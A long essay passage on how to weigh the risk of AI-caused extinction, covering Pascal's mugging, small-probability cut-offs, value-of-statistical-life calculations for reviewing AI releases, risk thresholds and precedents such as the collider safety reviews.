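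Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and all the later ones humanity can expect. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v.

The gain from halving this century's risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it for this century adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. If it is 1%, halving it adds half a percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth a hundred centuries, which is again half a century. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the expected future by the same proportion. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, which Kosonen puts at about 14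 billion lives, assuming 11 billion people who live for 80 years each.

Longtermists can avoid this limit if humanity is living through a *time of perils*, a short period of high risk followed by a long period of safety. For example, AI might be dangerous only until people learn to control it. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is probably false. A reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It also argues that a constant risk could be much lower than 0.1% a year, perhaps 0.01%. At 0.1%, humanity can expect to survive about another thousand years, so removing one percentage point of risk now adds about ten years to that expectation, compared with about a hundred years if the annual risk is 0.01%.

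This dispute matters a great deal for the claim that preventing extinction should take priority over every other good cause, but much less for deciding whether to examine AI developers. In Thorstad's own model, reducing this century's total risk by one hundredth is worth about 140 million lives.

The case can also rest entirely on people who are already alive. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, but has come to see it as an impractical detour. He writes that there is little need to argue about people a million years from now if AI threatens to kill everyone alive today by 2030. A higher risk means more expected deaths among people now alive, whatever happens in later centuries. Counting only the living omits something many people care about, since they would regret the end of humanity even if everyone now alive died peacefully in old age. A legislator can treat that concern as a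 further reason for care without putting a number on it.

### What goes wrong when the stakes have no limit

Counting only the living also limits the size of the loss. Without a limit, multiplying probability by loss can lead to absurd results. In *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment Bostrom developed from an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if the chance that he is honest is above zero, he can promise more days until paying him has a higher expected value than refusing.

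Pascal could block the trick by giving the mugger's story a probability of exactly zero, but Kosonen explains why this is a mistake. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, a probability of zero can never rise, yet a visit to the Seventh Dimension ought to make anyone less sure that the mugger was lying. She also retells a version in which the mugger asks Pascal for a pint of ale, saying that buying it will keep open a brewery whose vaccines can save humanity from a secret plague. He then warns that Pascal, as someone who maximises expected value, must spend every waking moment working out which of his actions is least likely to destroy the world.

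Häggström applies the same reasoning to crossing a street. A chance meeting in traffic could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He puts that chance above 10^−30 (one in a million trillion trillion). Bostrom's much larger estimates of the future population include space colonies and digital minds, and under some of them even a 10^−30 chance means trillions of expected deaths. Nobody could live by such calculations. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the underlying view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain good.

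Rejecting fanaticism has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 0.999 probability of working. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and its owner dies that night.

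There are three ways out of the paradox, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them hard to accept.

- *Recklessness* means accepting the final ticket. A reckless person would give up any certain good for a minute chance of something big enough. Recklessness also leads to gambles that are better than every one of their own possible results, and to preferring any chance of an infinite reward to any finite certainty.
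- *Timidity* means refusing one of the trades, however many extra years the devil offers. The usual justification is that value has an upper limit. But then help for hundreds of millions of very poor people might count for almost nothing if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies.
- *Intransitive preferences* mean thinking that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Someone with such preferences might pay for every trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

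The paradox also arises for losses, the relevant case for AI. Someone who is timid about losses would sometimes choose a 1% chance of an immense disaster over a 1.001% chance of a much smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas think this is even harder to defend than timidity about gains.

Schwitzgebel suggests another response in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024). People managed without decision theory for most of history, he writes, and they can put it aside when it produces paradoxes. That seems right for a probability of 10^−30, but it leaves open where decision theory starts to fail. Eight billion lives is a huge but fixed stake, so a mugger whose victim counts only living people cannot keep raising his offer. A 10^−30 chance of killing them all is an expected loss of almost no lives.

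### Ignoring very small probabilities

Many people's first reaction to the mugger is that such a remote chance should not count at all. Bradley Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in the early eighteenth century. Its supporters have proposed very different cut-offs.

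The Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000. He reckoned that this was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, and that reasonable men of that age do not worry about it. The philosopher Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, slightly less than the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. He accepts that other reasonable people may choose differently.

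| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Buffon's cut-off | Condorcet's cut-off | Monton's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 0.1% | 8 million | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| One in a million | 8,000 | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

A chance of 1% is a hundred times Buffon's cut-off, and 0.1% is ten times it. Anyone who wants to ignore the risk from AI on these grounds must therefore show that the risk is far below the estimates of most experts and superforecasters. At one in a million, the answer depends on whose cut-off is right. Buffon and Condorcet had a single person's risk of death in mind, and their figures are much harder to accept for a whole population. If 8 billion people each ran an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, about 800,000 of them would die.

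People often act on chances of about one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the examples of engineers who guard against very rare failures and citizens who vote although a single ballot almost never decides an election. Kokotajlo (2018) adds the example of wearing seat belts. He finds it hard to construct a view that rules out work on existential risk without also ruling out such ordinary precautions.

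Cut-offs also have a technical problem, because the size of a probability depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid that destroys humanity between one and two o'clock in the afternoon on 4 January 2055. If someone splits any catastrophe into enough periods, the probability for each period becomes negligible. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous figure. The game is obviously worth playing, but each payment is so unlikely that someone who ignored all small probabilities would have no outcomes left to consider. Similarly, a sceptic could divide a 10% risk from AI into thousands of detailed scenarios and dismiss them one at a time.

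Small differences near the cut-off also matter far too much. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a person might give up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize, but nothing at all for a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of it. Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores improbable states will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A developer who followed such a rule would have no reason to make a system safer once its estimate of the danger fell below the cut-off.

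*Tail discounting* fixes some of these problems. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and leaves out only the extreme ends, so dividing an outcome into smaller pieces makes no difference. Kosonen argues that it would not leave out extinction even if the probability were tiny. Extinction is probably not at the extreme end, because a future full of suffering could be worse and is not very unlikely. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than extinction cannot use that argument, but to justify leaving extinction out, they would still have to show that its probability is below the cut-off.

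### One person's share and the whole enterprise

The chance that one person can prevent a catastrophe is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. Kosonen imagines a donor with $10,000 to give. She assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that a billion dollars spent on safety research would reduce this chance by a hundredth of its size. The billion dollars would then lower the probability by 1 in 100,000, and the donor's share would lower it by 1 in 10 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore the donor's contribution. Condorcet would only just count the effect of the full billion, and Buffon would ignore that too.

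If everyone ignores their own small chance of preventing a disaster, it can happen even though nobody wants it. Kosonen illustrates this with an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. Every operator decides that firing is not worth the small cost, and the asteroid destroys the world, though together they could almost certainly have saved it. She concludes that people who ignore small probabilities should consider what the group can achieve. A reader commenting on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that outlines her argument, objected that people who judge actions by their results have no good reason to do this. A donor controls only their own donation, so it is unclear why the combined effect of other people's choices should change what the donor ought to do.

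The objection has much less force against a legislature. A law that applies to every developer changes how all of them behave, so the relevant probability is how much the law reduces the total risk. If the risk is 0.4% and scrutiny would remove one hundredth of it, the reduction is 1 in 25,000, or 320,000 lives saved in expectation. That probability is still small enough for Buffon to ignore, which is a better reason to doubt his cut-off than to reject the law.

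Developers can also make a risk look negligible by dividing it up. A company might truthfully say that each of its decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten thousand such decisions across the industry would add up to a risk of about 1%. A regulator who reviews one training run or release at a time therefore also needs an estimate of the total risk.

### A lower bar for bigger disasters

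*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Its author, the philosopher Huw Price, thinks public debate about AI neglects this basic rule of safety. Suppose a precaution does as much harm as losing ten lives but would certainly prevent a disaster. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the precaution is worthwhile when the disaster's probability is above 1%. If it would kill 8 billion, the probability only has to be above about 1 in 800 million.

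Price derives an unequal burden of proof from this rule. Hospital emergency departments accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse than examining a healthy patient. Criminal courts instead risk acquitting the guilty, because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. Price argues that wrongly dismissing the danger from AI would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously, so people who want to set it aside need much stronger evidence than those who want it examined. He criticises the journal *Nature* for a 2023 editorial that dismissed warnings of extinction as fearmongering, arguing that its editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

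Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned the night before the January 1986 launch that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Thiokol at first recommended a delay. A NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. In effect, NASA asked the engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous, when it should have asked for evidence that it was safe. The comparison with AI is imperfect, as Price accepts, because the Thiokol engineers had designed the part that worried them.

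A rule that requires a lower probability to justify action as the claimed disaster grows seems vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes a far-fetched threat large enough to demand a response. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny, and that decision makers have to rely on experts to filter out silly claims. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so because people who choose to study a danger may be more inclined to believe in it.

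The burden of proof also depends on the proposed action. Price's own example of the criminal court shows that the burden should be heavier when a false alarm would do serious harm, so a review could require little evidence and a ban much more.

### Precaution without probabilities

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe well, so some people would prefer a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility theory. The simplest alternative is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

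Maximin does not work as a general rule. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that it would stop someone from flying to another city for a much better job, because the plane might crash. It is also even easier to exploit than expected value, because a mugger's threat works however improbable it is. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed limiting maximin to cases that meet conditions he took from John Rawls. Decision makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that nobody could accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes the mugger's. Deciding whether a threat is realistic requires a rough judgement of its probability, but that is easier to make than a precise one.

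AI clearly meets Gardiner's condition that reliable probabilities are missing, and extinction is an outcome nobody could accept. His condition that people care little about the gains they would give up is much more doubtful. A person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what advanced AI could achieve. The test therefore supports a ban only weakly, because a ban would give up those gains. It supports scrutiny more strongly, because most of the gains would still arrive, only somewhat later.

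The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to precautionary rules. He argues that doing nothing also carries risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. Refusing to build nuclear power stations, for example, may mean burning more coal. The objection also applies to AI. The worst outcome of building it is extinction, but humanity could also go extinct without it, in a pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. Maximin cannot choose between the two options because it considers only how bad the worst outcome is, not how likely it is.

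Sunstein does keep a narrower principle for possible catastrophes to which officials cannot assign probabilities. He allows them to concentrate on removing the worst case, provided that the cost is not excessive and the precaution does not create a comparable danger. A review with a fixed deadline could meet both conditions fairly easily, since it would delay any help AI might offer against other threats by only weeks or months. A review that could go on for years would need almost as strong a justification as a ban.

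## Working out what scrutiny is worth

A legislator who agrees that AI developers deserve closer scrutiny still has to decide how much money and delay it is worth. Economists can answer that kind of question for small risks because people regularly put a price on them, for example by taking dangerous jobs for higher pay or buying smoke alarms.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,420 for work that raises their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average, the added risk will kill one of them, and together they receive $14.2 million. Economists call this total the *value of a statistical life*. It is roughly what a large group of people would pay to have one fewer death among them when nobody knows whose it would be, not the price of any particular person. American agencies mostly estimate it from wages, while European ones more often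 ask people directly. The figure of $14.2 million comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current version took effect in March 2026. The equivalent for 2012 was $9.1 million.

Governments use the figure to judge safety rules. If a new type of road barrier would save five lives on average, the department can count the benefit as $71 million and compare it with the cost. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to make such calculations for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that paid too little attention to the results. A regulator who wants to examine AI developers may therefore have to make a similar calculation.

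In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley apply the method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and assume that this would reduce the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the disaster would kill at least five people in nine, the programme would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at only $7 million, the bottom of the official range when they wrote, and discount the total by 7% a year because the benefit might not arrive until the end of the decade. The benefit is still worth $646 billion. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

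These figures leave out future generations and foreigners, so people who aren't longtermists could also want such spending. The weak point is the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to agree that, across a thousand worlds like this one, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is a modest guess, but still a guess. They also argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19, which happen about once a century. There is no similar record of AI disasters to support the spending on AI. But work on AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme, and on their most cautious assumptions it would only have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 65,000 to be worth the money.

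### A break-even rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single review of a single decision, such as whether to release a model. Let *p* be the probability that the decision causes a catastrophe, and *r* the share of that risk that the review removes. The review may also add some risk elsewhere, for instance by helping a less careful rival to take the lead. Call that *q*. If *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, *C* the direct cost of the review and *D* the benefit lost through delay, the review is worth doing when

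(p × r − q) × L > C + D

For example, valuing the lives of 340 million Americans at $13 million each, a little below the official figure, makes L about $4.4 quadrillion. If p is 0.1%, r is 1% and q is zero, the review reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is worth about $44 billion. If the review employed a hundred specialists for a year at half a million dollars each, it would cost $50 million, about a thousandth of the benefit.

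None of these inputs is a measurement, so it helps to see what happens when they change.

| Change to the example | Value of the review before costs |
|---|---|
| No change | $44 billion |
| p is 1% | $440 billion |
| p is one in a million | $44 million |
| r is 0.1% | $4.4 billion |
| L is half as large | $22 billion |
| q is 1 in 200,000 | $22 billion |
| q is 1 in 100,000 | Zero |
| q is 1 in 50,000 | Minus $44 billion |

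If p is one in a million, the review is worth slightly less than its specialists cost. The estimates of AI risk discussed earlier cover decades and the whole industry, so p for one ordinary release could be that low. A regulator could then review fewer decisions, or review a company's whole programme at once.

The last rows matter most. When q is larger than p × r, the review increases the total risk, and a larger L only makes the result worse. High stakes therefore don't make every review worthwhile. In the example, an added risk of 1 in 50,000 is enough to make the review harmful, and nobody can measure a risk that small. The value of a review can depend on whether oversight pushes work towards less careful companies, which is a question of evidence. But q is negative if the review finds a flaw that other developers share and they fix it too.

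### When reducing the risk is expensive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what a whole country should spend. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

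In Jones's main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

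The main result does not seem to follow from its own assumptions. In this scenario, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return less than they cost. The working paper appears to compare the value of a whole life with one year's spending, although the spending goes on for ten years. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. He is right on the simpler point that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth a great deal, provided that someone has an effective way to avoid it.

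When Jones reduces the risk to 0.1%, the best amount to spend is zero, yet in the worked example a review is worth $44 billion at the same probability. The results differ because safety costs far more on Jones's assumptions, under which removing the first hundredth of the risk would take about 3% of a year's GDP, or more than $800 billion. A review that did the same for $50 million would be a bargain. A sceptic should therefore worry less about what the reviewers cost than about whether a review can really remove 1% of the risk.

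### Lives that faster AI might save

The greatest harm from a review may be that it delays the good a system would do. If advanced AI can cure diseases, people will die waiting for it, and a fair calculation has to value their lives as much as those lost in a catastrophe.

In the worked example, the review saves 3,400 American lives on average. If 1% of the population dies each year, about 9,300 Americans die every day. Ignoring its direct cost, a 30-day review therefore breaks even if the delayed model would have prevented about 113 of those deaths each day, or 1.2%. A model that writes better software will not prevent nearly that many, but one that quickly cured a common cancer might.

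Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for counting these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die each day. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it then increases life expectancy as long as

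(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone at once. The launch passes this test at any risk below 97%.

That number depends heavily on its assumptions. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom tries discounting future years by 3% a year, so that distant years count for less. Applied to the original two lifespans, with a constant yearly chance of death, this lowers the cut-off to about 44%. He also accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, although the toss would not change their life expectancy. He counts only people who are already alive, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

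Bostrom's more realistic models favour some delay. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after an AI system becomes available, because researchers can then study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports reviewing a finished system before release more than it supports halting research early. The plan is less reassuring if a finished system is already dangerous while its makers are testing it.

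Jones reached a similar conclusion about medicine in an earlier paper. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

| What each doubling of income adds to wellbeing | Faster growth only | Unlimited wealth at once | Faster growth, and half as many deaths a year |
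|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last doubling | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the first row unappealing because, with slightly different assumptions, it would justify almost any risk of extinction in return for infinite wealth. In the other rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, since people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer life can justify a larger risk because life is also what extinction would take away. Anyone who objects that a review would cause delay should therefore point to the deaths AI could prevent rather than to economic growth.

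Delaying a model by a month for review does not necessarily delay a cure by a month, particularly if researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Bostrom himself points out that new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, so he doubts that systems just short of full superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly. Some reviews can also take place while the developer is doing other work, so they cause no delay.

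AI might also prevent other catastrophes, in which case delaying it adds to q. Shulman and Thornley quote Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have about a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 40,000 each month. If a new model would end this danger immediately, delaying it for a month would add more risk than the review in the worked example removes. If it would end only a hundredth of the danger, the added risk would be 1 in 4 million and would hardly matter. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes a similar comparison for advanced AI in general, and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The argument depends on the assumption that AI protects people against such threats sooner than it creates new ones, and a model that designs a vaccine might also help someone design a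 virus.

### Why a review can pass when a halt fails

A halt removes all of the risk from a release, at least if no rival goes ahead. With p at 0.1% and the same L, that is worth $4.4 trillion, a hundred times as much as the review. But a halt also gives up all of the model's benefits. If the technology transformed the economy, those benefits could be worth far more than $4.4 trillion, which is about 15% of a year's American GDP. The halt would then fail the test, while the review would pass because it would give up only a few weeks of the benefits.

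Jones's cut-offs have the same limitation. They show when building the system is better than never building it, but not whether people could have the benefits at a lower risk. Suppose a society would accept a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for rapid growth, and the actual chance is 3%. If its only choices are to build the system now or never, it should build it. But if it could reduce the risk to 2.9% with a month's delay and a little money, it should do that first.

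### Where these values stop working

The value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk and makes no sense as a price for certain death. A worker who accepts $1,420 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not accept $14.2 million to be killed, and could not pay that amount to be saved. The $4.4 quadrillion in the worked example, about 150 times yearly US economic output, is meaningful only when multiplied by a very small probability.

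Dividing the total by the number of people is a useful check. The $44 billion comes to $130 for each American, which most people could pay, to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. By the same method, removing a 1% risk would come to $130,000 each. That is more than a year's income for most people, so it is outside the range of the choices used to estimate the prices. The calculation still shows that the risk is very serious, but the exact figure means little.

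The other difficulty is that extinction kills everyone together. A worker who takes a dangerous job knows that if they die, their children and their country will probably go on. Jones's model doesn't account for this. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's own chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people see the two as different and might therefore accept less risk. There is some precedent for valuing some kinds of death differently from others. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths in accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant.

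Asking people what they would pay to prevent extinction may not show how much scrutiny is worth. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study how the risk of one's own death and the risk of human extinction affect people's willingness to plan ahead. Having children can partly make up for the risk of one's own death, because someone the parent cares about will still enjoy the future, but it can't make up for the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who expect extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to pay now to prevent it. A low figure in a survey might therefore reflect this impatience rather than a small loss.

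The total also depends on whose lives it includes. The worked example counts only people in the United States, which leaves out more than 95% of humanity. Valuing the other lives at local rates would make a life in a poor country worth less than one in a rich country, because people with less money can pay less for safety. A regulator can avoid this by reporting lives saved alongside dollars. On average, the review in the example saves 3,400 lives in the United States and 80,000 worldwide.

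### What a review has to find out

A review reduces risk only if it detects a real danger, someone acts on the finding, and the action works. Suppose the review has a 10% chance of detecting the danger, the developer has a 50% chance of acting on the finding, and the action removes a fifth of the risk. Multiplying these gives the 1% used in the worked example. If the developer would release the model whatever the reviewers found, the second number is zero. The review is then worth nothing for that decision, however good its tests are, though it might help with a later one.

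A test must also give different results for dangerous and safe systems. Suppose that one model in a thousand is dangerous, and that a test raises the alarm for 10% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. For every dangerous model the test caught, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and the delay from each of them belongs in D. A test that caught 80% of dangerous models, with false alarms for 1% of safe ones, would raise the chance to about 7%. An alarm from this test would justify a serious delay, while one from the weaker test could justify little more than further testing.

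Testing can also bring a launch forward. Bostrom models a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work goes on. More dangerous systems are more likely to fail each test, so the developer's best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and keep waiting after failures. A fixed waiting period, by contrast, delays safe and dangerous systems equally.

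Before ordering a review, a regulator can ask the developer and the reviewers which results would change the decision, and how. One result might lead to release for a small group of users, another to the removal of a dangerous capability, and a third to more training or no release. The results need to arrive while those choices are still open. If nobody can name a result that would change the decision, the money would be better spent on developing a test that could.

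## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

A regulator who weighs costs and benefits anew for each release must do so while a company waits for the answer. Many industries instead use a *risk threshold*, a limit set in advance on the probability of a given harm that a regulator or company will accept. In American civil aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

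### Thresholds for risk and for capability

A risk threshold for AI might allow a new model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts this with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards before going further. One example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate risk. But the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society could defend itself.

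Governments also use *compute thresholds*, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to choose which models to examine.

In mid-2024, the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all relied on capability thresholds. OpenAI's original framework, since revised, rated a model from Low to Critical in four areas, for instance: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest of the four became the model's overall rating. OpenAI called these ratings levels of risk, but they described what a model could do, not how likely it was to cause harm. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies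 promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording allowed them to define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities.

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds to make decisions. As an invented example, suppose that the limit is the one above, an extra 1 in 10,000 a year, and that five groups a year would use the model to attempt an attack. Without the model, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If the model tripled that chance, each group would add 2 in 100,000 to the total, and the five together would add 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold is therefore a tripling of a group's chance of success. A developer could look for signs of this by testing whether volunteers with the model complete the necessary steps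 more often than volunteers without it.

The number of groups is the weakest part of this calculation. If there were fifty, the model would reach the limit by raising each group's chance by only 20%. Intelligence agencies know more than developers about how many such groups exist, so a company would struggle to set the threshold properly on its own.

Choosing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common threshold also allows comparison between dangers. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept a hundred times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

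### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

The earliest recorded limit on the risk of ending the world comes from the Manhattan Project's study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists worried that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Those who judged this very unlikely gave no probability in their report.

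In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the Manhattan Project's laboratories. In her account, which appears in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton said that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, rejected this in 1976, saying that no such probability had ever existed and that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible".

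The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck's article. But Kent cannot see how any calculation could have produced the number. When he asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". A later retelling, News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives Compton's figure as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's.

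Buck's account is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the test was, but better evidence of the risk a senior scientist would accept during a war, in a project he thought might decide whether the Nazis ruled the world. A risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive.

### The collider reviews

In 1999, newspaper stories suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. Physicists gave most attention to the *killer strangelet*, a speck of hypothetical matter that would fuse with ordinary atomic nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet. Five assumptions would all have to be true for this to happen, and physicists had strong theoretical arguments against three of them.

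Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that didn't depend entirely on those arguments. High-energy particles from space have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to those planned at Brookhaven. If such collisions easily produced killer strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. A committee appointed by Brookhaven used the Moon's survival to calculate the highest risk consistent with the evidence. Over the collider's planned ten years, that limit ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. The other group, whose report CERN published, used the rate at which stars explode and calculated a limit of 1 in 50 million.

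These figures are upper bounds, and the real risk could have been zero. Kent objects to how the physicists described them. The CERN group called 1 in 50 million "a safe and stringent upper bound". The Brookhaven committee said the bounds in its first draft, which were as high as 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The CERN group's bound allowed for 120 expected deaths, and even the Brookhaven committee's revised bounds allowed for up to 60,000. He argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public.

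The Brookhaven committee removed the reassuring phrases after Kent complained, and wrote that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knows, the laboratory did not ask the government to reapprove the experiment. His wider complaint is that the scientists a laboratory happened to consult set the limit ad hoc, by their own standards and after seeing the results. He wants society to agree on limits well before a risky experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

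Kent's own limit starts from a British rule for nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million a year. An accident of this kind might typically kill about five people. Killing 6 billion is roughly a billion times worse, so Kent divides the limit by a billion and gets 10^−15 a year, or one in a quadrillion. He estimates that the Earth could support another 10^17 lives, and counting those future generations lowers the limit to 10^−22 a year.

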